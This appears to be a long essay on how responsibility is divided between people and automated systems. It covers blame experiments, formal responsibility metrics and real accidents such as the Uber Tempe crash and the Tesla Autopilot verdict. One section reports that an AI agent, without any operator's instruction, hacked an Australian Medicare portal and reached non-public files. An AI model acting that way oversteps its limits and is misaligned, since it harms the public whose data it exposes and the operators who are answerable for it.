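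Real cases also reach the public with photographs, opinion pieces and statements from company lawyers. The samples are narrow, since Nyilasy and colleagues and Carro and Lagnado both recruited English speakers online. Each team also used a single setting for all its studies, a bank's lending team in one case and a hacked bank in the other. Opinions may shift as people get used to AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

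It is also unclear what people mean when they give a machine 78 out of 100 for blame. Awad and Levine consider several possibilities. Participants might want someone to punish the machine, "whatever that may mean". They might be treating the machine as a stand-in for the company, which would explain why a car and its manufacturer received similar ratings. Or they might blame it only as people blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes. In that last case, a high score would not be evidence about whether machines can be morally responsible.

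The blame people assign to an AI also depends heavily on which other parties the question lists. When people could also blame the programmer, the company and the government, they gave the AI about 8 points out of 100. If a question lists only a user and an AI, people who want to blame the company cannot do so, and some may give the AI a higher score instead.

### Whether such judgments are evidence of responsibility

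If most people who read an accurate account of the wrongful refusals blamed the loan officer, even Strawson's followers, who give such reactions the most weight, would ask whether that blame was appropriate.

Ordinary people's judgments of blame deserve some trust. People ask about causes, intentions, duties and abilities, roughly the same things philosophers ask about, and when one driver makes an obvious mistake, they blame that driver. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities help keep blame accurate by expecting people to point to evidence for it. But a participant who moves a slider in an online study faces no such pressure, because nobody asks her to defend her answer to the person she has blamed.

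The best reason for doubt comes from Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They gave 250 people a story in which an automated car suddenly asked its driver to take over, the driver failed to, and the car crashed. The driver had been paying attention in some versions, and in others had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but their ratings of the driver's ability had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. Whether the driver had chosen the distraction made no significant difference.

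Participants might defend their answers by saying that the driver was at fault for becoming distracted, just as a driver with epilepsy may be at fault for setting out. This defense works for the podcast, but much less well for a mind that wanders during a long, dull stretch of supervision. Participants may also have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job, since Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal and role responsibility. The driver did have that job, but having it does not show that the driver deserved blame.

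Some of the other patterns are harder to defend. Brown's blame nearly halved when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, but no theory of responsibility makes a user less culpable because his software has more than one component. Nyilasy and colleagues regard their own result as a similar error, since participants had no reason to prefer either team member and should, they think, have split the responsibility evenly. Their result is less clearly an error. If machines cannot be morally responsible, half is too much to assign to an AI, however little anyone knows about what happened. The right answer may then be that the human bears all of the moral responsibility or that nobody bears any, and participants could not give the second answer on a slider between two names. Whether the result is a bias depends on what kind of responsibility the slider measures and whether a machine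 can bear it.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, distinguish being responsible from being held responsible. *Hiding Behind Machines*, which used punishment as a sign of blame, cautions that its findings alone do not necessarily have moral significance, because people can punish without ethical justification. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, goes further and argues that when a robot does harm and no one is a clear candidate for blame, the urge to punish someone cannot justify punishment. He thinks people should instead take responsibility for the urge, much as they might for an implicit bias.

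These arguments count mainly against treating an overall blame rating as a verdict. Observers may be more useful on narrower questions. Beckers and colleagues' participants understood quite well how distraction had reduced the driver's awareness and ability, so if they misjudged the driver, they did so only when assigning blame. An inquiry into the loan refusals could likewise ask outsiders whether an officer with one minute per file could reasonably have spotted a steady salary, and leave open what should follow from their answer.

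## How to measure each party's share

Observers who rate the loan officer mix up what she caused with what she deserves, and their ratings change with the wording of the story. An investigator who only wants to know how much she contributed to a refusal could try to calculate it. The result would measure causal responsibility, which may matter for blame but does not determine it.

Researchers have proposed two different formulas. One applies to a single decision and counts how many other things would have had to change for the person's action to determine the outcome. The other applies to a long run of decisions and measures how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the machine's output is known.

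### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the vote is 11–0, none of them could, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped to cause the victory. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as

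1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to reach a situation in which the party's own action decides the outcome. A party that is not a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election N is 0, so each winning voter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before one more switch could tip the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

Suppose the bank lets the model, the officer and her manager each vote on a proposed refusal, and two approvals are enough for the refusal to go out:

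| Who approves the refusal | Model | Officer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Model and officer only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When all three approve the refusal, the officer could not have stopped it alone. One other party would have had to vote against it first, so N is 1. When only she and the model approve, either could have stopped it, so N is 0 for both. The formula gives a person and a machine the same score for the same vote, but Carro and Lagnado found that people see the human as more of a cause.

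These scores add up to 1.5 in the first row and 2 in the second, so a court could not use them directly to divide compensation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that although the degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1, it does not behave like a probability. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a fixed total among contributors. It would give each party a third in the first row and each of the two approvers half in the second.

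The score also depends on which causal links the investigator includes. If the officer copies the model's vote, changing the model's vote changes hers too. The model alone could then have stopped a refusal that all three approved, so its score rises from 1/2 to 1, while hers stays at 1/2. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Her score is 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the investigator's causal model records whose rock hit the bottle and whether it allows for the possibility that Billy's accurate throw missed. Two honest investigators who agree on everything that happened could therefore report different scores.

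### What the party expected

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing the facts, but the people involved had to act without knowing all of them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second quantity, the degree of blame, as a party's expected degree of responsibility given what it believed before it acted. To calculate it, an investigator lists the situations the party thought possible, multiplies the party's degree of responsibility in each by how likely the party thought that situation was, and adds up the results.

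Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the bank's model has approved a refusal and the officer is about to do the same. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that her manager will approve it too, her expected responsibility for the refusal is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. But the harm is the refusal of a qualified applicant. If she thinks only 5% of the applicants whom the model rejects are qualified, her degree of blame for that harm is 0.05 × 0.55, or about 0.03. Now suppose she never opened the file, and that anyone who read it would have thought the applicant 90% likely to be qualified. Judged by what she would have known if she had read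 it, her degree of blame is 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.5.

Her score is therefore about eighteen times as high when based on what she should have known as when based on what she believed, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. This is the old dispute over culpable ignorance. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed, but a lawyer would argue that the danger is well documented and that he should have checked.

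"Blame" here is also a technical term. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken. By their definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he did wrong depends on what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had.

### When one step depends on another

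Most work at a bank is a series of tasks rather than a vote. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies the same ideas to a plan that lists the tasks, who does each one, and which must come first. In the paper's example, one crew must lay cables for traffic signals before another surfaces the road over them. If the project finishes late, the plan helps distinguish a crew that neglected its task from one that could not start because of someone else's failure.

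Their version of the score is 1/k. In simple plans, k is the number of failures that would all have had to be fixed for the plan to succeed. If only the cable crew fails, it scores 1. If both crews fail, each scores 1/2.

This gives a surprising answer to the problem of many hands. In the bank example, the engineer skipped a test, the manager set a quota of one minute per file and the officer stopped opening the files. Each scores 1 if any one of them could have prevented the wrongful refusals by acting properly, but only 1/3 if all three would have had to act properly. So the more chances the bank had to avoid the harm, the higher everyone's score. That seems defensible for causal responsibility, since in the first case each of them could have stopped the harm alone. Nor can anyone lower her score by pointing to colleagues who could also have stopped it.

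The calculation is quick when each step in the plan can become possible in only one way. In more complex plans, the amount of computation can grow very fast with the number of steps, because a computer may have to search many combinations of changes.

### How much the machine leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, think that counting changes is of limited use for designing systems. It applies to one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs to know how much an operator will contribute on average in a world full of chance. Operators and machines also influence each other, so neither simply adds a vote. Douer and Meyer measure the operator's share as

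H(Z|Y)/H(Z)

where Y is the automation's output, Z is the action finally taken, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy of Z is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the proportion of cases that end in action z, and Σ means adding up over all the possible actions. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that always turns out the same way has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y. (In the full version of the formula, Y also includes the data the machine collected and its analysis of them.)

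The operator scores 0 if an observer who knows the machine's output can predict the action with certainty, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help the observer predict the action at all.

Suppose the model recommends refusing 20% of applicants, and the officer follows 95% of its recommendations to refuse and 95% of its recommendations to approve. Out of 1,000 applicants, she refuses 190 of the 200 the model would refuse and 40 of the 800 it would approve. That is 23% of all applicants, so H(Z) = −0.23 log₂ 0.23 − 0.77 log₂ 0.77 = 0.778 bits. Given the recommendation, the only remaining uncertainty is whether she departs from it, which she does 5% of the time, so H(Z|Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.286 bits. Her score is 0.286/0.778, or about 0.37.

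| How often she follows the model | Applicants refused | Uncertainty about the decision | Uncertainty left once the recommendation is known | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 0.904 bits | 0.722 bits | 0.80 |
| 95% | 23% | 0.778 bits | 0.286 bits | 0.37 |
| 99% | 20.6% | 0.734 bits | 0.081 bits | 0.11 |

The score differs from the percentage of decisions an officer changes. An officer who departs from the model one time in five scores 0.80, because half of her refusals are then ones the model did not recommend, and its output is a poor guide to what she will do.

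Her score depends on her role as well as her habits. In the bank's original arrangement, she reviews only the recommended refusals, and the approvals go through without her. If she confirms 95% of those refusals, her score is about 0.08 instead of 0.37. But each refusal still needs her confirmation, so by Chockler and Halpern's formula she scores 1 for every wrongful refusal she confirms. The two scores are compatible because the first measures her influence on the bank's lending as a whole, while the second measures whether she could have stopped a particular letter from going out. The second is the relevant score when an applicant complains about their own refusal.

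### Calculated, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer also calculate what an operator's share should be before anyone uses the system. They assume that she is rational, knows how good the machine is and gives its output the right weight. They describe her and the machine by their sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell what it is looking for from everything else. Their main example is an operator who supervises an autonomous weapon. When the weapon's sensitivity is more than double hers and both have the same priorities, her calculated share falls below 20%, even though she has the final say on every target. Her calculated share is the same whether she must authorise each attack or can only veto it, though the calculation ignores how long she has to decide.

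*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment on whether people behave this way. Sixty students played quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. A rectangle appeared on a screen, and the student had to accept or reject the item it represented. Defective items tended to have taller rectangles than good ones, but their heights overlapped. The experimenters varied this overlap to control how well students could do on their own. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Each student judged 100 items with a system that was correct 69% of the time and 100 with one that was correct 87% of the time. Students lost more points for accepting a defective item than for rejecting a good one.

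Douer and Meyer then compared the calculated share with the share they measured from the students' choices. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it, and turned the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for felt responsibility:

| Student | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
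| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The calculation put the four combinations in the right order, and three of the four predictions were within 13 percentage points. The exception was the less accurate students with the accurate system, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the light too often, so they did worse than the system would have done alone.

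A second experiment, with 30 less accurate students, repeated this result. The calculated share was again 12% and the measured share 43%. The experiment also tested the less obvious prediction that a sensible person should rely less on a system set for different priorities, even if it is good at telling defective items from good ones. Half of the time, the students used a system that was just as sensitive but had such a low threshold for flagging defects that it also flagged 65% of the good items. The calculated share rose to 73% and the measured share to 85%.

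Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the calculated and measured shares across both experiments. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because the correlation compares only six averages from conditions chosen to lie far apart, and a correlation can be nearly perfect even when one prediction is wrong by 34 points. The formula is good at predicting when people will contribute more or less, but poor at predicting how much they will contribute when the machine is much better than they are. This exception matters, since banks and hospitals often buy a system because it outperforms their staff.

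Felt responsibility correlated closely with the measured share (0.94). It seemed to depend mostly on how good the students thought the system was, and less on what they had contributed. But the questions were about reliance, so the students may only have been reporting that they had followed the light. They also answered a separate question about whether a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Even for the accurate system, the average answers were 4.3 among less accurate students and 5.0 among accurate ones, both above the middle of the scale. People can apparently think that the machine did most of the work and that the person is still responsible for it.

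### People who do the task and people who watch

An operator knows how much she relied on the automation, but her manager has to guess. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had 30 pairs of students do the same task. One student, the actor, classified the items while the other sat behind and watched. All the actors were of the less accurate type. Their measured share of responsibility was 81% with the weaker system and 49% with the accurate one, compared with calculated values of 69% and 12%.

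| | Weaker system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's contribution as the actor rated it (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Actor's contribution as the observer rated it (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both actors and observers saw that the actor contributed less when the system was better, but observers saw a smaller difference. When asked at the end which system the actor had relied on more, actors leaned strongly toward the accurate one and observers only slightly. The weaker system and the actor were equally good, but observers who saw that system first rated its ability above the actor's, while actors rated it below their own.

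Douer and Meyer warn that managers may hold operators responsible for errors when the operators were right to trust the system. They also report that in an earlier study of a factory control room, managers considered operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. The student experiment gives this only modest support, because observers did not rate the actor's contribution significantly higher than actors did when averaged over both systems, and no one asked them about blame. The experiment does suggest that a manager who watches an operator will underestimate how much a better machine changes the operator's contribution.

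### Influence without good judgement

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) proposes using the entropy score to measure meaningful human control, which is human involvement strong enough to make a person responsible. It argues that such control requires some causal responsibility for what happens. That is reasonable, but it makes influence only a requirement for control, so finding influence does not show that control is present.

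Suppose the model wrongly refuses 10 of 1,000 applicants and wrongly approves 40. One officer reads the files carefully and overrules it in exactly those 50 cases. Another overrules it in 5% of cases at random. Both follow it 95% of the time, so both score 0.37. But the first officer leaves no errors, while the second corrects two or three, introduces about 47 new ones and leaves the bank with about 95. Their scores are the same because the measure uses only how often each decision follows each recommendation, not whether the decision was correct.

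The less accurate students were a real, if milder, case of this. Their 46% was influence they would have done better not to use.

Strangely, an officer who always did the opposite of what the model recommended would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision. An officer who worked through every file independently and reached the same conclusion as a very good model 99% of the time would score 0.11, the same as one who clicked "confirm" without looking and slipped once in a hundred cases. The formula measures what the operator adds beyond the machine's output, not whether she would have caught an error, which is closer to what philosophers mean by control.

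Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. If an operator overruled a machine once in 10,000 decisions and prevented an explosion each time, her score would usually be close to zero, even though most people would want to keep her in the job.

Treating a low score as an excuse would be the most serious mistake. The officer who follows the model 99% of the time may have little influence because the model is very good and she has little to add, or because she stopped opening the files. If a low score reduced her blame, she could reduce it further by checking even less. Comparing her measured share with the calculated one helps a little to distinguish these cases. A measured share far below the calculated value might suggest neglect, and one far above it might suggest meddling. But the calculated value assumes that her abilities and the machine's stay constant, and Douer and Meyer acknowledge that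 it leaves out the effects of time. An officer with one minute per file could fall short of it through no fault of her own.

### Judging a single decision

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, after failing to act on a warning from its own risk system. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether ignoring a warning is always a fault, given how many false alarms such systems produce. They propose two measures for a single case, because the question can't be answered with an average over thousands of decisions.

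One measure of the operator's share is how far her own information, rather than the machine's, shaped her estimate of the situation. It is 0 if her estimate is exactly what the machine's information alone would support, and 1 if it is what her own information would support. If both support the same estimate, the measure is 0.5, so an operator who independently agrees with the machine is no longer treated as if she did nothing.

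The other asks how reasonable her action was. It compares the expected value of what she did with that of the best available action:

e^U(chosen) / e^U(best)

where U is the expected value of an action given what she knew, and e is the constant 2.718. Suppose the officer thinks an applicant is 70% likely to repay, and counts a repaid loan as +1, a default as −1 and a refusal as 0. Approving is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it scores 1. Refusing scores e^−0.4, or 0.67. If she were 95% sure of repayment, refusing would score only 0.41.

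This deals with the officer who overrules the model at random, because most of her exceptions would go against the evidence in front of her and score badly. But the result depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying them all by ten changes the 0.67 to 0.02, although the choice is the same. Anyone comparing two officers would have to fix the scale beforehand.

A larger problem is that the measure scores an officer's decision against the information she had. If she never opened the file, she knew only that a generally reliable model had recommended refusal. Following that recommendation was then the most reasonable thing to do, so she scores a perfect 1.

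### Adding what each party should have known

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) factor in what each party is expected to know when assigning responsibility. They object that using the Shapley value can put more blame on parties simply because they contribute more to the task. They also think an AI system should be judged by what it ought to consider, not only by what its actions changed.

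Their framework first judges the decision to use the system at all. It takes the chance of a bad outcome with the joint system and subtracts the chance with people working alone. If the bank's error rate rose from 4% to 6% when it brought in the model, the degree of blameworthiness would be 0.02, before a discount for any savings. If the error rate fell, the degree would be 0. This fits the earlier argument that a bank does no wrong by installing a model that makes fewer mistakes than its officers did. Whoever applies the formula must decide how large the discount should be.

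For a particular error, Qi and colleagues consider a system that decides alone when it is confident and refers the case to a person when it is not. They ask whether a person working alone would have avoided the error, and whether the system referred the case:

| | The person alone would have got it right | The person alone would also have got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI referred the case | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule | The person |
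| The AI decided by itself | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule |

Expected knowledge makes a difference in the bottom right-hand cell. Asking for help would have changed nothing there, so by Chockler and Halpern's test the failure to ask did not cause the error. Qi and colleagues still hold the system responsible, because it could not predict that the person would fail too, and they argue that it should always allow for the possibility that she would do better. The person is not responsible for errors in cases that never reached her.

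One test of the framework used chest X-rays, with a simple neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. Of the 158 errors, the stand-in alone would have avoided 73. It would have made the other 85 too, but the AI had referred only 2 of those to it. The framework therefore assigned 2 errors to the stand-in and 156 to the AI and the designers of its referral rule. The result shows that an overconfident AI can leave its human partner responsible for almost none of the errors, but it doesn't measure the share of real doctors, who get tired and can be swayed by a suggestion.

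The framework treats the person's knowledge much more crudely than the machine's. Once a case reaches her, the framework does not account for how long she had or what the file contained, so it holds an officer with one minute per application responsible for the same errors as one with an hour.

This approach also has trouble with cases where the machine misleads a person. Suppose a model's prediction about a loan applicant is uncertain, so the case is referred to a loan officer who would have correctly approved the loan from the file alone. She sees the model's low score and refuses instead. Because she would have decided correctly without the model, the definitions assign responsibility to the model and the designer of the referral rule, even though the rule worked as intended and the officer had the evidence in front of her.

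## What happens to responsibility after real failures

After a real accident, reporters, accident investigators, prosecutors and juries each decide who was responsible, by different rules and at different times. If the bank's refusals became a scandal, the loan officer would be easy to identify because she was the most directly involved, and she might take blame that belonged to others.

### The moral crumple zone

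Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in one crucial tank, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had known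 about the clogged pipe for weeks but had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish points out that this phrase usually means the operator's error, not the designer's.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Pilots learn early to lower the nose in a stall, and these pilots had about four minutes. But at very steep angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot did lower the nose, the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though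 not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

### What would count as evidence

Elish claims both that blame concentrates on the nearest person and that this person had little control. Showing that an operator was blamed is therefore not enough, because she may have deserved it. A case supports Elish's idea if investigators found that other people had more control or knowledge and the operator still took most of the blame. A case counts against it if the operator could easily have prevented the harm, or if the others were blamed roughly in proportion to what they did.

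Elish herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. She notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and that the technicians could not see that anything was wrong. If this explains why the press blamed the computer, we should expect operators to get most of the blame while an accident is news, and less as investigators learn more.

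In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight 447. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). The president of the victims' association said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated" (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person who died. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, and both said they would take the new verdict to France's highest court.

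The verdict is weaker evidence than it looks. The pilots were dead, so prosecutors could try only companies. France's crash investigators had put more weight on the crew's mistakes, and Insurance Journal reports that analysts did not expect the ruling to change regulators' views. As a moral judgement, "solely" also implies that the pilot who held the nose up against his basic training bore no responsibility, though panic and poor preparation may well excuse him.

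### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. Elish describes how news coverage shifted to Vasquez after footage showed her looking down before the impact. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault.

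The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in which to react and prevent the crash. But the NTSB also listed failures by Uber:

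- The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it ignored where she had been before. It could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect exactly that.
- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. When researchers later recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down significantly before hitting it.
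- The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over, and then not to brake hard if that would only soften the collision.
- About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

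The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney wrote a short letter finding "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She made this decision months before the safety board finished its report. She sent the question of charges against the operator back for further review.

Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a different phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether that was true. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its Arizona tests.

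Vasquez does not fit the idea of a moral crumple zone very well, because she had a good deal of control. Automation makes inattention more likely, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of it. But a driver whose mind wanders has a better excuse than one who starts a video at the beginning of a trip. If Vasquez was watching the video, she deserved some blame whatever Uber did.

The case is a better example of a company that got too little blame. Uber's managers chose the braking rules and the staffing, and they could have checked their own cameras to see what operators were doing. They made these decisions in advance, with time to think, whereas Vasquez's lapse could have been harmless on most nights. This does not prove that anyone at Uber committed a crime, but it suggests that an operator who deserves her punishment can still shield others from the punishment they deserve.

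### The Autopilot verdict in Florida

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

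In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The plaintiffs' lawyer had argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

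The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups asked the appeals court to overturn it, arguing partly that it would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want it reversed. Their fallback request, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, is to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), one of the groups supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

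If the verdict stands, it will count against any claim that the nearest person takes all the blame. McGee received the larger share of the blame, but he had taken his eyes off the road.

The jury's percentages divide legal responsibility and do not measure moral blame. They have to add up to 100, so one party's share falls when another joins the case, even if the first party's conduct was the same. If McGee had bent down for his phone in a car without Autopilot, he would presumably have been 100% responsible. It would be odd to conclude that he was a third less to blame because he owned a Tesla. Moral blame has no fixed total, as List argues about companies and their members, so McGee and Tesla could each be fully to blame for their own conduct.

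The payments match the percentages of responsibility even less closely. Tesla was assigned a third of the responsibility but all of the punitive damages. In France, a statutory maximum limited each company's fine for 228 deaths to a few minutes of its revenue. If these sums measured moral blame, Tesla's conduct would have been hundreds of times worse than Airbus's.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

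Someone was in the driver's seat in Tempe and Key Largo, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes a failure with nobody in a comparable position. Although no operator had ordered it to, an AI agent from OpenAI hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026 and gained access to public and non-public files.

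The Australian government made the breach public in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed with how late the company had disclosed it. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports these events and adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. Australia may have caused some of the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

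So the company answered for the agent, in the sense that a prime minister could demand an explanation from its chief executive. Whether anyone at OpenAI was to blame for the breach itself is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the staff who ran the agent could have foreseen such a breach and what limits they had put on the agent. If they had taken every reasonable precaution, this could be a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The late disclosure is easier to judge, because people who know about a breach decide when to report it. That may be why so much of Albanese's criticism concerned OpenAI's response.

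| | Who had control | Who had knowledge | Who bore blame or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Vasquez could have braked. Uber decided how the software braked and how many operators to use | Vasquez knew her job was to watch the road. Uber knew its software was unfinished and could have checked how operators behaved | Vasquez has a conviction and served probation. Uber paid a settlement and faced no criminal charge |
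| Key Largo, 2019 | McGee could have kept his eyes on the road. Tesla designed Autopilot and its safeguards | McGee knew he had looked away. The plaintiffs said Tesla had misled drivers about the system | The jury gave McGee 67% and Tesla 33%. Tesla owes about $243 million unless it wins its appeal |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI built the agent and could limit what it did | OpenAI knew of the breach and, in Albanese's view, disclosed it too late | OpenAI took the public criticism. Australia had to find out what else the agent had reached |

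### Why famous cases prove little

Tempe is the only case in which the operator clearly fared worse than the company. But these accidents can't show whether moral crumple zones are rare, or whether they have become less common since 2018, because they are not typical. They became famous because people died or the technology was new, and most failures involve neither. Newspapers may never report on a nurse who loses her job after following a faulty alarm, or on a manufacturer that quietly pays compensation for its mistake.

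The cases also differ in too many ways for anyone to tell whether the automation affected who took the blame. In Vasquez's case, prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. The victims who sued Tesla had good reason to pursue a defendant with money. The French pilots died in the crash, so nobody could charge or sue them. Vasquez might well have faced the same charge if she had been watching a show while driving an ordinary car.

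A better test would examine every reported accident of one type over several years, including those that never made the news. One group of researchers would rate how much control each party had, without knowing who was later blamed. Another would record the firings, charges, settlements and headlines. If operators regularly faced harsher consequences than their control justified, that would be strong evidence for Elish's claim. An experiment can test a narrower claim by changing one fact and keeping the rest the same.

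### How the threat of liability changes behaviour

In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults acted as jurors in an imaginary malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist worked without AI, and in others an AI system had either missed the abnormality too or found it.

According to a summary by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 72.9% of the mock jurors judged against the radiologist when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of the case. Bernstein explains in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all. Jurors were more lenient when the radiologist and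 the AI had agreed.

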